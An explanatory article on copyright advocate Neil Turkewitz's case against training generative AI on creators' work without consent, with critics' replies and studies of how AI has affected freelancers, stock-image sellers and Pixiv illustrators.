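# Neil Turkewitz on generative AI and the displacement of creative workers

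## Neil Turkewitz's career and view of art before generative AI

Neil Turkewitz is a copyright policy specialist and former recording-industry executive who campaigns against training generative AI on creators' work without their consent. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video using patterns learned from large collections of existing works. Training adjusts the software's internal numbers using copies of those works. Turkewitz objects on both moral and economic grounds. He argues that the finished systems compete with the illustrators, writers and musicians whose work was used to train them, and that copyright law and AI ethics should both take into account the commissions, sales and jobs those people lose.

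Several of the ideas behind that position predate the image generators of 2022. After a long career working for record companies, Turkewitz set them out in disputes over piracy, search engines and YouTube.

### From the record labels to consulting

Turkewitz worked for about three decades at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which Peoples, in *For the Record*, describes as the trade group for record labels' business and legal interests in Washington. He was executive vice president, international, when he left in May 2016. Sherman (2016), in *A Tribute To RIAA's Neil Turkewitz And An Extraordinary Career*, says he worked there for 29 years, while Manne (2016), in *Truth on the Market welcomes our newest blogger, Neil Turkewitz*, says 30.

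Much of the job was treaty-making and enforcement abroad. The biography *Neil Turkewitz*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, lists work around the TRIPS Agreement, the 1994 treaty that requires World Trade Organization members to meet minimum standards for protecting copyright, patents and trademarks. It also lists the Internet Treaties of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. These two 1996 agreements adapted copyright to digital networks. It is harder to judge how large a part Turkewitz played. Manne credited him with coordinating a worldwide effort that led to the WIPO treaties, and Sherman, the RIAA's chairman, named both projects among the initiatives Turkewitz had "spearheaded". But Manne was welcoming him to a new job, and Sherman was writing a farewell. The biography mentions only "participation" in the negotiations.

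Turkewitz was also vice chairman of the committee through which companies advise the US Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative on intellectual property, and he sat on the board of the US Chamber of Commerce's Global Intellectual Property Center.

In November 2016 he became senior policy counsel at the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that applies economics to legal questions. His posts for the blog Truth on the Market defended property rights and legal controls online. One, *Why the Canadian Supreme Court's Equustek decision is a good thing*, welcomed a ruling that made Google stop indexing websites that offered infringing goods. He now runs Turkewitz Consulting Group and belongs to the Artist Rights Alliance, an advocacy organisation led by working musicians.

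Turkewitz comes from the rights-holding industry, though some of his current associates do not. Labels and musicians both lose when somebody copies a recording without paying, but they disagree over who owns the recording and how to split the money. Once a musician signs a right over to a label, the label can license it. This matters for any argument about "creators' consent", because the person who made a work and the company that controls it may want different things.

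### What copyright protects, and fair use

Copyright gives an author control over the copying of a particular expression, such as a specific text, melody or drawing. It does not cover ideas, facts or style. A painter can stop a company from printing her canvas on a mug, but another painter is still free to adopt her palette and brushwork.

Turkewitz accepted these limits and used them to defend copyright against the charge that it restricts free speech. In *Copyright Flipped On Its Head*, a guest post on the music-business site Hypebot from about 2018, he pointed out how much copyright leaves free. Anyone may take the idea in a work and express it differently. If an idea can be expressed in only one way, copyright doesn't protect that expression either, under a rule called merger. A related rule, *scènes à faire*, leaves unprotected the elements that a subject makes unavoidable. On his account,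 copyright encourages people to publish ideas because they can do so without losing control of their own wording. The same rules later posed a problem for artists who complained that AI systems imitated their style.

Someone who wants to copy protected expression normally needs a licence, meaning permission on agreed terms and usually for payment. The broadest American exception is fair use, which judges decide case by case by weighing four statutory factors:

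- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new;
- the nature of the copied work, with imaginative work getting more protection than factual work;
- the amount taken, and how important that part was to the whole;
- the effect of the use on the market for the copied work, or on its value.

The last of these, the fourth factor, has become a main battleground in lawsuits over AI training.

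Turkewitz tended to describe fair use more narrowly than US courts apply it. In 2018 he called it "theoretically limited to certain special cases" that neither conflict with a normal use of the work nor unfairly prejudice the creator's legitimate interest. That wording closely tracks the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, as set out in Kaufman (2025), *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing*. An exception must pass every step of the treaty test, so one that conflicts with the normal exploitation of works fails. An American judge, however, can find some market harm and still allow the copying because the other factors outweigh it. Turkewitz had spent a career on international copyright rules, and he interpreted fair use through them.

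### Art as more than information

His view of art is clearest in a dispute from early 2018. The United States was renegotiating NAFTA, its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and the film and music industries wanted changes to the agreement's copyright provisions. Opponents of the changes launched EveryoneCreates.org, a website that collected stories from musicians, authors and filmmakers about how much they owed to the internet and fair use. Techdirt's *How We Got To The Point That Hollywood Is Trying To Attack* (2018) presented the site as an answer to trade bodies that were trying to weaken fair use and "safe harbors", the rules that protect online platforms from liability for what their users upload. Techdirt is a technology-policy blog, and its founder, Mike Masnick, was a leading voice in the campaign.

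Turkewitz replied in *On the Internet, Everyone Is A ____(fill in the blank)* (2018), a Medium essay that the film studios' Asia-Pacific trade body reprinted. His first complaint was about the word "creator". Nearly everyone is creative, he wrote, but filming a dog chasing a squirrel is not the same as making *The Shape of Water*, and a weekend footballer is not Messi. He thought the campaign had confused this common trait with the original work that people do for a living. He also argued that money matters because it lets artists keep working, which benefits the public.

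Turkewitz's second complaint was that EveryoneCreates rested on an unspoken picture of people as "faceless and undifferentiated inputs into a database", in which no input is better than any other. He linked this picture to "the march towards the Singularity", the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. He countered that each person's work is unique and that copyright lets an individual "give or deny consent" to its use.

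The passage is striking to read after 2022, because a training set is literally a database of inputs. In the 2018 essay, however, Turkewitz criticized platforms that earned money from material they had not licensed. He wrote nothing about training, so the passage should not be read as a forecast. The campaigners did not describe anybody as a database entry either. Masnick claimed that the internet lets people make things, find an audience and even earn money without going through a gatekeeper. Turkewitz inferred the bleaker idea and attributed it to his opponents.

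Turkewitz valued copyright as much for the power to refuse as for the power to charge. *Copyright Flipped On Its Head* describes it as an individual's right to say yes or no to the most powerful interests in the world, and treats that right as worth having even when it slows things down. Turkewitz summed up the point with a pun, that copyright "rewards the singular by standing in the way of a dehumanizing Singularity." An artist might use copyright to bargain with a publisher, to keep control of a self-released album or to give the work away, and in each case the decision is the artist's.

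This is a moral argument that does not depend on lost sales. A novelist whose book earns nothing has the same claim to refuse as one whose book sells millions. The economic argument, by contrast, requires evidence that somebody's income has fallen or will fall.

### The economic argument before AI

Turkewitz also objected on economic grounds to the term "fair use industries", which the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, used for businesses that rely on the exception. He considered the term close to a contradiction. He reasoned that if whole industries depend on unauthorized uses, those uses probably do significant economic harm and so are probably not fair.

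A large industry shows that unlicensed uses are valuable to someone, but it doesn't show that authors lose by them. A search engine that displays a line from a book may make a lot of money and also help sell a few extra copies of the book. The fourth fair use factor concerns the effect on the market for the copied work, and the user's revenue is at best indirect evidence of that effect.

Turkewitz made a stronger argument about exposure. Platforms often told musicians that free circulation was good publicity. He agreed that unknown artists struggle, but he objected to others deciding for them whether to release their work for free, and he pointed out that promotion does not provide an income for someone who lives by licensing. He gave a similar answer to people who said that weaker copyright would free artists from exploitation by labels. He wrote that copyright is "their only leverage",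 so weakening it would leave them worse off in every negotiation. This argument is strongest for artists who have kept their rights.

Critics took these views to be the RIAA's. In an essay apparently written in 2017 for Fair Use Week, an annual event at universities and libraries, Turkewitz had rejected the idea that copyright should strike a balance between owners and the public. He argued that letting creators earn a living is itself the public interest, because it produces the works that the public wants. He also wrote as one of the copyright owners, saying "we actually care about creators and preserving the creative process."

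Techdirt's *Former RIAA Executive Attacks Fair Use* answered Turkewitz almost line by line. It argued that fair use serves free expression, education and access to knowledge, not merely a wish for cheap goods. It said the creative process hardly needed rescue, since more music, film and writing was appearing than ever before. It also said that record labels had taken songs from African American musicians, given them to white performers and claimed the copyrights, which made a lecture on misappropriation from a former RIAA executive "a bit rich". Techdirt thought services such as Patreon, Kickstarter and YouTube did more for working artists than the labels did. The post carried a correction because it had first placed Turkewitz at the MPAA, the film studios' trade body.

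The jab about the labels' history is a fair comment on who is making the claim about creators' livelihoods, but it doesn't rebut the claim. The point about volume is more serious, but the number of songs in the world is a poor measure of how many people can live by writing them, since output can rise while the typical income falls. Turkewitz also offered little evidence in the exchange. The passages that Techdirt quoted contain no income figures, and Techdirt gave none in response.

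Turkewitz's allies cite the same career in his favor. Sherman praised his "encyclopedic knowledge of international copyright law", and Manne presented his treaty work as a qualification. Both views of his career have some merit. He knows the rules well from negotiating copyright treaties, but after three decades representing record labels he is also likely to see unlicensed copying as wrong before anyone has measured its effects.

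### How training copies works

None of these essays dealt with AI training, which raises a problem that piracy does not. A developer first collects works by copying them, and software then turns the copies into numbers. Kaufman explains that the first step for text is tokenization, in which a program cuts the text into tokens (roughly words or parts of words) and gives each one a number. Each token also gets an embedding, a row of numbers that represents its meaning based on the words that tend to surround it.

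During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage. The software compares each prediction with what the author wrote and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely next time. Many image generators are trained in a similar way. The software adds visual noise to copied pictures and adjusts the model until it can remove the noise, using captions to connect pictures to words. After training, the model can produce new text or images without access to the originals.

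Commentators disagree about whether a trained model is a copy of the works it was trained on. Kaufman, an executive at the Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses published works, argues that the numbers stored in a model may count as copies, translations or adaptations, since models can sometimes reproduce long passages word for word. This shows that some works can be recovered from a model, but not that all of them can.

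The initial copying is much less controversial. In October 2019 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for public comments on AI and intellectual property. Engine Advocacy, a start-up advocacy group that Turkewitz had listed among the "copyright skeptics" the year before, conceded that unauthorized copies made while gathering data could infringe, depending on fair use. The office's *Federal register notices* lists OpenAI and the RIAA among the commenters, but not Turkewitz.

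*Fair Learning*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, described decades in which copyright owners and courts had allowed or ignored copying by computers. The litigation over Google's book-scanning project gave developers some reassurance that such copying was legal, but other rulings suggested otherwise. The technology was also changing, from programs that mine text for information to systems such as MuseNet, OpenAI's music generator, which learn from existing works to make new ones.

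A system of that second kind tests a principle that Turkewitz had stated in two essays. He wrote that artists compete with other artists all the time, and that copyright only spares them from competing with themselves. One essay described this as competition from "unauthorized versions" of an artist's own work, and the other as competition from "unauthorized uses" of it. Both phrases cover a pirated album, but they differ for a new song by a machine that trained on a songwriter's catalogue. The song may not be a version of anything she wrote, so under the first wording it is just another rival. Under the second, the training was an unauthorized use of her songs, and the rival exists because of it.

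## Turkewitz's objection to training without consent, and the replies, 2022 to 2026

Artists began to complain about unlicensed training soon after image generators reached the public in 2022. In Senate testimony the following summer, the artist Karla Ortiz (2023) said developers had taken creative people's work "without our consent, without any credit, and without any compensation".

In 2018 Turkewitz described copyright as a power to give or deny consent, and he later applied the same idea to AI. In posts on Bluesky in October 2025, he wrote that current AI models depend on exploitation. He objected that Meta's wish to remove "frictions" left no room for consent. (Asking permission is a friction because it takes time and the answer may be no.) He also wrote that controls on the output of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, fail once a work is in the training data.

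These are short posts and they leave gaps. With the gaps filled from his earlier essays and from his allies, the argument has five steps:

1. Developers copy works without permission. Turkewitz makes this charge himself.
2. The finished system sells its output to the people who used to buy from the creators. Turkewitz's older essays object to artists having to compete with unauthorized uses of their own work, but the detail about AI comes from allies.
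3. Creators lose income. This also comes from allies.
4. Fewer people can afford to make art, so less of it gets made. Turkewitz argued before AI that money keeps artists working. His allies make the forecast about AI.
5. Developers should therefore get consent before they train. This is Turkewitz's own position.

Turkewitz's older moral argument goes directly from step 1 to step 5 because it never depended on lost sales. Steps 2 to 4 add an economic reason that depends on what buyers do. Those steps could also be true of a system whose makers had asked everyone's permission first.

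### Two allied texts from 2024

The fullest economic claims come from musicians. The Artist Rights Alliance's *200+ Artists Call on AI Developers, Tech Platforms Not to Devalue Music* (2024) announced an open letter from the group, to which Turkewitz belongs. The letter objected in particular to training on music without permission to produce "copycats" and to using AI "sound" to dilute royalties.

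The second practice can reduce songwriters' income because many streaming services set aside a pool of money and divide it by share of plays. Suppose a service pays out $1 million for 100 million plays, or one cent a play. If AI tracks add 25 million plays and the pool stays the same size, each play earns 0.8 cents, and a songwriter whose audience hasn't changed loses a fifth of her income from that service. If the service owns the AI tracks or gets them free of royalties, it keeps their share of the pool.

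The letter's signatories credited AI with "enormous potential to advance human creativity", but asked platforms to pledge not to develop or deploy music tools that "undermine or replace the human artistry of songwriters and artists". The pledge makes no exception for tools whose makers paid for their training data.

*Promoting Competition in AI* (Lowery, 2024) makes a different argument. David Lowery, a founder of the bands Camper Van Beethoven and Cracker, teaches music business at the University of Georgia. He wrote the submission for a forum held by the US Justice Department and Stanford's business school. He had also signed the alliance's letter, so the two texts are not independent.

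Lowery names three groups who are losing out. Graphic artists compete with image generators that trained on their work and can imitate their style. Voice actors lose work to clones of their own voices. Musicians find streaming services filling up with royalty-free AI recordings. His evidence is mostly press reports, including one in which a Hollywood executive says that everyone is using AI but is afraid to admit it. This is decent evidence that AI is being adopted, but it doesn't show how many jobs disappeared.

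Most of the submission is about monopoly, as the forum required. Microsoft had told the US Copyright Office that a consent requirement would shut out start-ups because only a few large companies could afford to run licensing programmes. Lowery calls this a smokescreen. He argues that if everyone must pay, a start-up with a better idea can outbid a large company for the works it needs, whereas free data favours whoever already has the most computers. He points to American music streaming, satellite radio and cable television, where the law obliges owners to license on set terms and a few firms dominate. He finds lively competition in video streaming, where owners can bargain freely.

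The comparison is weaker than he makes it sound. Cable and satellite companies also dominate because wires and satellites are expensive. A start-up with a better idea may still lack the money to outbid Google.

The two texts also differ on whether a developer may sell music that replaces musicians. Lowery's plan would permit this if the developer paid for its training data. He accepts that training could displace other sources of income, and he wants licence fees so that people still have a reason to record. A company that took the alliance's pledge could not sell such music.

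### Opting out or asking first

Many developers prefer an opt-out to prior consent. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive and UK deputy prime minister, has said that training on music shouldn't require artists' consent. RouteNote's *Non-musician on AI* uses the word "implausible" to summarise his view of such a requirement.

Opt-out schemes often fail in practice because many work by location, with the owner of a website telling crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) to stay away. An illustrator can do that for her own site, but not for Instagram or a fan's blog that reposts her drawings. Rasin (2025) concludes that under such a scheme it is "essentially impossible" for rightsholders to consent effectively.

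Another kind of opt-out applies to individual works. Artists built the site Have I Been Trained, where people could search for their images in the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion and mark them as off limits. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, promised to honour the requests, and within months they covered more than 80 million artworks. AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* objected that this shifted the burden from the developer to the artists, who had to find out about the site and search it themselves.

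Critics also cite the low take-up of opt-outs. When AudioSparx, a music library, agreed a training deal with Stability AI, only 10% of its members opted out, according to *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*. Music Business Worldwide's *Generative AI opt-outs are unfair and unworkable* compares that figure with polls in which 93% of musicians in Australia and New Zealand, and 94% of visual artists in the UK, said AI companies should pay rights holders for training. It infers that most people never learn they can opt out or never get round to it.

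That is plausible, but the AudioSparx figure is poor evidence for it. The library had negotiated a deal, and a musician who thinks developers should pay might reasonably stay in it. News publishers, which have lawyers, are a better example. More than 40% of the 100 most popular English-language news sites were not blocking any AI crawlers in February 2024, fifteen months after ChatGPT appeared.

Turkewitz's point about Sora 2 concerns timing, since a filter that blocks images of a famous character changes the output but leaves the character's influence in the model. *Human Made, Human Paid*, published on The Trichordist, an artists' rights blog that Lowery helps run, compares training to baking a cake. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove a work's influence after training, but the blog warns musicians not to believe anyone who promises to take their songs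 back out later. Turkewitz goes too far if he means that output controls achieve nothing, since a studio gains something when Sora stops producing its characters. But the filter doesn't help an animator whose unknown short film was used to train the system on how people move, because she needed someone to ask her before the training took place.

### People learn from other people's work too

The most familiar reply is that human artists also learn by studying others' work, usually without paying. Cybernetic Forests' *The Guild of St. Luke* reports that audiences often raise the example of apprentices who copied their masters. The legal article *Fair Learning* argues on policy grounds that machine-learning systems should generally be free to train on databases, whether or not copyright covers the contents. This is partly because broad access encourages people to compile data and open it to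 public scrutiny.

giovanh (2025), in *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, adds a worry about enforcement. Anyone who can view a work has the technical means to train on it, so a right to forbid training would separate in law two things that go together in practice. The blogger notes that some owners already act as if they have such a right. Since October 2024 Penguin Random House has printed a notice in its books forbidding their use to train AI.

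Ed Newton-Rex has given the best-known answer. He is a composer who founded an early AI music company, led music generation at Stability AI, and now runs Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies models whose makers had permission for the copyrighted works they used. At a Washington forum covered in Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer*, he accepted that artists have always learned from one another and called this "part of the social contract of being a creator". In his view, that contract does not cover companies that scrape everything they can, often against creators' wishes, to build "a highly scalable competitor".

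One strength of this argument is that it doesn't depend on any claim about how neural networks work. A guitarist who puts out a record expects some teenagers to learn her solos and a few to compete with her for gigs one day. Those teenagers take years to get good and can play only one gig at a time. Nobody who released a record in 1995 had any reason to expect a rival that could learn from every record at once and then supply every advertising agency in the world. The argument's weakness is that a social contract is loosely defined and hard to enforce, and musicians never explicitly agreed to let teenagers study them either.

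The Trichordist's *There Is No 'Right to Train'* stresses a different contrast, that people don't make exact copies of everything they read. This matters for copyright, which regulates copying, but less for the ethics, because a machine that read each book once and kept no copy would compete just as strongly.

*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes that legislators account for scale by creating a "learnright", a new exclusive right to license AI training, on the ground that machines take in information far faster and more cheaply than people do. The learnright would add to existing rights, and it is uncertain how far those cover training.

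### What copyright is for

Another reply is that artists may lose commissions, but copyright should not prevent this. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble and McSherry (2026) argue in *EFF to Courts* that copyright is supposed to promote new markets, new ideas and new creators, and that using it to protect existing gatekeepers helps "neither the public nor individual artists". On this view, a jingle writer who loses work to software is in the same position as a portrait painter who lost sitters to photography.

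Turkewitz had answered an earlier version of this argument by equating creators' livelihoods with the public interest. Lowery applies that idea to AI, predicting that music-making will "become destabilized and decay" if training becomes one of the main uses of recorded music and nobody has to pay for it. Newton-Rex says some creators have already stopped publishing online because they expect AI companies to take their work and compete with them.

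If many creators withdrew, unlicensed training would fail the foundation's own test. But some withdrawals do not show that many creators will withdraw, and this is the hardest of the five steps to establish. The total amount of music could well rise if AI helps more people make songs. The disagreement would then be about whether listeners lose anything when fewer of those songs come from people who write them for a living. The objection also does not affect the direct route from step 1 to step 5, because a person who believes that a novelist may refuse for any reason will not be persuaded by statistics on output.

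### Labour or property

Some critics of AI companies think artists are wrong to rely on copyright. In *Labor not property*, Parker and Goldenfein (2025) call resistance to generative AI "entirely justified" but argue that a campaign based on copyright will mostly enrich record labels.

In June 2024 the three major labels sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups that generate songs from written prompts. The labels' main complaint is that the companies copied recordings to train on them. Parker and Goldenfein say the systems learn general facts, such as how drumming differs between country and hip-hop. They argue that using copyright to charge for those facts amounts to claiming a kind of property in rock music itself, and they note that white performers grew rich on Black musical styles because nobody could own a style.

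This seems overstated. A fee for copying particular recordings doesn't stop anyone from playing rock, and a developer could learn about drumming from recordings it licensed or ones whose copyright has expired.

Parker and Goldenfein are more convincing about money. No developer will negotiate with each musician, so labels and licensing bodies will do it, and a musician who wants to keep her songs out of training may find that no label will sign her on those terms. If the fees are divided by streaming share, the ten most-streamed artists would take about 36%. The total will probably be small, because software that makes background music appeals to platforms only when it costs less than royalties. They ask, "if license fees were equivalent to royalties, why bother?" They would rather treat creative output as labour, with minimum standards and stronger bargaining power, and run generative AI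 platforms as public utilities.

Other scholars have similar doubts for different reasons. Mantegna, in the essay *ARTificial*, warns that stretching copyright to fit generative AI could stifle innovation and still fail to secure consent, attribution or compensation. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) says critics of AI turn to copyright because of mistaken assumptions, including that anything valuable must belong to someone and that unauthorized copying is wrong in itself. The second assumption is close to the first step in Turkewitz's argument. He would presumably answer that the creator's right to refuse is the central issue, and that denying it begs the question.

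He could also repeat his older point that copyright gives artists their leverage. A freelance illustrator with thirty clients has no single employer to bargain with, so a labour remedy would need new law before it could help her.

Property rights and collective bargaining may be less opposed than either side suggests. In October 2026 the American Federation of Musicians began a campaign in connection with talks over its recording agreement with the major labels. According to The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid*, the union wants players to have the right to approve or refuse AI training on their performances, along with credit and payment. It is using collective bargaining to seek a share of what the labels, which already license recordings for AI, earn from property rights. Helienne Lindvall, who leads a European alliance of composers, raised the same worry for songwriters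 in a keynote on The Trichordist. She complained that songwriters know almost nothing about the deals between labels and AI companies, or whether writers will get anything from them.

### Artists who use the tools

Creative workers don't all want the same thing from AI. In *Artists Using Generative AI*, Timm, Dadabots and colleagues wrote to the US Copyright Office in 2023 as professionals who use these tools and wanted a say in policy. Authors Alliance (2023) passed on accounts from writers who used AI for research, creative work and routine tasks. In October 2026, Yavuz wrote *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*, after the pope had criticized AI's effects on human creativity.

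A strict consent rule could hurt such people by making the tools more expensive or less capable. That is a reason to consider their interests, but it doesn't show that other artists owe them free material. A person can also like the tools and want the rule. One musician, in ArtReview's *AI Art and the Problem of Consent*, expresses a deep belief in "AI-augmented expression", has trained neural networks on "fully consenting data", and calls new ways of handling consent vital.

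### A model that asked everyone

Licensed models already exist. Newton-Rex led development of Stable Audio, which he says trained only on licensed music. ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, moved into music in 2025 with deals covering catalogues from independent labels and a large publisher. Dataconomy's *Artists Rights Alliance consisting of top celebrities raise against AI* (2024) observed that such models could still take work from people who write music for television commercials.

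If an advertising agency buys ten pieces a year from a composer at $3,000 each, then replaces her with a music generator, she loses $30,000 a year. She loses the same amount whether the generator trained on her back catalogue without permission or only on music by other people who agreed and were paid. In the first case, she can also object that the generator's developer used her music without asking.

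The complaints can come apart the other way too, as with a poet whose books earn nothing and who still objects that nobody asked.

Most campaigners treat training without consent and the displacement of workers as one issue, and in practice the two often occur together. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Copyright* treats job replacement as a separate concern. Bracha (2024), in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, likewise wants to keep fears about authors' livelihoods from distorting the treatment of copyright-based businesses. The separation is awkward for Turkewitz's allies, who ask for consent as the remedy but often describe the harm as displacement.

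### What payment or refusal would repair

Payment would help the composer in the first version of the story, but probably not much. If the developer pays her $200 for the use of her catalogue, she is still $29,800 worse off. A right to refuse protects her dignity and her control over her music, but it protects her income only if leaving her music out of the training data makes the generator worse at replacing her. Leaving out one composer's music rarely has that effect.

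If thousands refused, the effect might be different, but experts disagree. Newton-Rex says companies that license will end up with models "just as capable, just as powerful". If he is right, the industry can get consent without weakening its models, but the composer still loses her client. The legal scholar Matthew Sag has argued that licensing cannot solve AI's training-data problem. If Sag is right, a consent rule might slow displacement by making the tools scarcer or worse. It is hard to argue both that the rule would do developers little harm and that it would save artists' jobs.

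In *Consent and Compensation*, Pasquale and Sun (2024) start from the same worry as Turkewitz's allies, that generative AI may displace the workers whose unpaid output it needs. They propose a streamlined opt-out that would let copyright owners have their works removed from AI companies' databases. They also propose a levy on AI providers, with the proceeds going to owners who don't opt out and whose works the companies use without a licence.

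The levy has clear advantages over suing, since an illustrator wouldn't need a lawyer or a label willing to negotiate for her. But the consent half of the proposal, an opt-out, would not meet the objection Turkewitz made in 2025. The work may already have shaped the model by the time its owner objects, which is his complaint about Sora 2. Lowery would object to the levy itself, because it lets companies use works first at a price the owner didn't set, much like the compulsory licences he blames for low pay in music.

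A levy for copyright owners would also miss some of the people AI displaces. A staff artist whose employer owns her drawings would have no claim. Nor would a graduate who has published nothing and can't find a first commission because the agencies that once hired beginners now use AI.

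## What studies have found about creators' work and income, 2023 to 2026

The artist Kelly McKernan's income reportedly fell by 33% after McKernan's pictures went into the training data for Midjourney, an image generator. Newton-Rex mentioned the case at the Washington forum that Publishers Weekly covered. The drop in income doesn't show whether McKernan lost work, whether AI caused the loss, or whether training on McKernan's own pictures caused it. To attribute the loss to AI, a researcher has to estimate what McKernan would have earned if image generators had never appeared. Attributing it to the training requires a different estimate, of what McKernan would have earned if Midjourney had been trained only on other people's pictures.

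Most research since 2023 asks whether creators lost work and whether AI was the reason.

### Early figures from freelance websites

In the same talk, Newton-Rex quoted figures that Publishers Weekly attributes to Upwork, a freelance hiring website. Job postings for writing fell 8% after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and postings for more complex writing fell 18%. Graphic design postings also fell 18% after image generators arrived. Publishers Weekly gives no comparison group, so the figures don't show whether postings for other kinds of work fell too, as they may when clients have less to spend.

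In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that postings for writing and coding jobs on a large freelance platform fell 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, relative to jobs that need manual skills. Postings for image creation fell 17% after the image generators came out. The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and paid better, but freelancers faced more competition for them. The comparison can't rule out that problems in a particular trade caused some of the decline. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* mentions the crisis in the video-game industry, which buys a lot of artwork.

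In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou describe their study of Upwork freelancers' earnings. Copyeditors, proofreaders and others in text-heavy work won about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less, relative to freelancers in less exposed work such as video editing. Designers saw similar losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Freelancers with the best records lost the most, perhaps because clients could now get comparable work from freelancers who charged less and used AI. The data stop six to eight months after each AI launch and exclude earnings outside Upwork.

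A 21% fall in postings and a 2% fall in contracts may both be right, because many postings never lead to a hire and a copywriter who sees fewer postings can bid for other work. All these figures are now dated, since they come from the first months of tools far weaker than today's.

### Translators

Another early study, described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market*, analyzed freelance postings from January 2021 to September 2023 and compared skills that AI could replace with skills it hardly affected. According to *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or grew. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) adds that short-term jobs fell most.

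Postings on one platform don't show what happened to translators who work for agencies or have regular clients. Pay and conditions may also have changed. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes platforms imposing poorly paid post-editing, in which translators correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, and includes anecdotal reports of people leaving the industry. According to the paper, the market is splitting, with cheap work under threat and skilled translators still in demand at the expensive end.

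*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 professionals working across 11 languages. Several feared that AI tools were reducing the human judgment and checking that translation needs. Interviews like these help explain what translators object to, but a sample of 19 is too small to show how many jobs have been lost.

### An image marketplace that admitted AI

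Stock-image websites sell ready-made photographs and illustrations, mostly to businesses and publishers. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used a rule change to study one of the largest of these sites. In December 2022 the site began to accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but it did not allow AI images that featured real brands or were meant for news. For example, a seller could offer an AI picture of a plain tennis ball but not of a Starbucks cup.

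Goldberg, at Stanford, and Lam, at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated each of 1,841 search terms, 395 of them brand terms, as a small market. Their data cover about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. They compared the change in markets open to AI with the change in the brand markets, a method called difference-in-differences. If sales of human-made pictures fall for "tennis ball" but not for "Starbucks", a general slump in stock photography is unlikely to be the reason.

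The authors later revised their estimates. The new estimates appear in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), the Kellogg School of Management's announcement of a talk by Goldberg.

| Change after the site admitted AI images | May 2025 version | May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all kinds | +78% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | about 800 fewer a month | −15% |
| Active artists, all kinds | +88% | +47% |
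| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| Sales, all kinds | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | a substantial fall | −28% |

Some of these numbers changed a lot in a year, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but both versions show losses for people working without AI. The site charges the same for every image, so these artists couldn't keep buyers by cutting prices, and the harm appears as fewer sales.

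Buyers seem to have benefited, since they had more choice and bought more. The 2025 version also reported a 28% to 35% increase in variety. The newer abstract is less positive, reporting that AI images cluster in a narrow range, which may limit their value, while human artists have moved into niches.

The average quality of human-made images rose by about 2%. Goldberg's explanation, in Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, was that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave." The researchers measured quality with a model that predicts sales from what sold before AI arrived, so a "bad" artist is one whose images looked unlikely to sell. An original photographer with few customers could score badly.

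The brand markets are also an imperfect benchmark. Before the rule change, 82% of new images in them sold, compared with 24% in the other markets. If photographers who lost sales to AI switched to shooting branded products, the benchmark would rise and the estimated losses would be too large. Some of the artists counted in the 29% fall in active artists may have started using AI or moved to another site rather than given up.

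### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, the largest website for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. The NovelAI image generator, launched on October 3, 2022, was unusually good at that style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were.

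Unlike an illustration, which usually stands alone, a comic has to show the same character, with the same hair and clothes, in panel after panel. NovelAI could give a different result each time for the same prompt, so the researchers used comic artists as the benchmark for illustrators. Their main data cover 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023, and they focused on people who were already posting before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of those people switched mainly to AI. Newcomers posted most of the AI pictures, at about 15 a month each, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator.

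Established illustrators posted 10.1% less after the launch, relative to comic artists. Those who regularly linked to places where they sold subscriptions or books posted 14.3% less. The most prolific 1% posted about 15% less, while the least active half posted about 7% more, perhaps because some used AI for sketches or details.

Kim and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that illustrators were losing their audience. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they want to keep, and the site records the date of each bookmark. Illustrations received about 28% to 32% fewer new bookmarks than they would have had they followed the trend for comics. Illustrators need an audience before they can sell subscriptions or commissions, though bookmarks aren't income. This comparison is less reliable than the one for uploads, because illustrations and comics had already begun to diverge two months before the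 launch. The researchers think a big comics fair that August may explain the early divergence.

Their other explanation was direct competition. Much of Pixiv is fan art, so the researchers could compare franchises such as Pokémon and the video game *Genshin Impact*. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. A score of 0.5 means one AI picture for every two illustrations people used to post. They estimated that a franchise with that score lost roughly 45% more of its bookmarks per picture than a franchise with no AI pictures, and that illustrators devoted to it cut their uploads by roughly 7% more. The bookmark result is statistically strong, but the upload result is weaker, because chance would produce a link that large about one time in 13 if competition had no effect.

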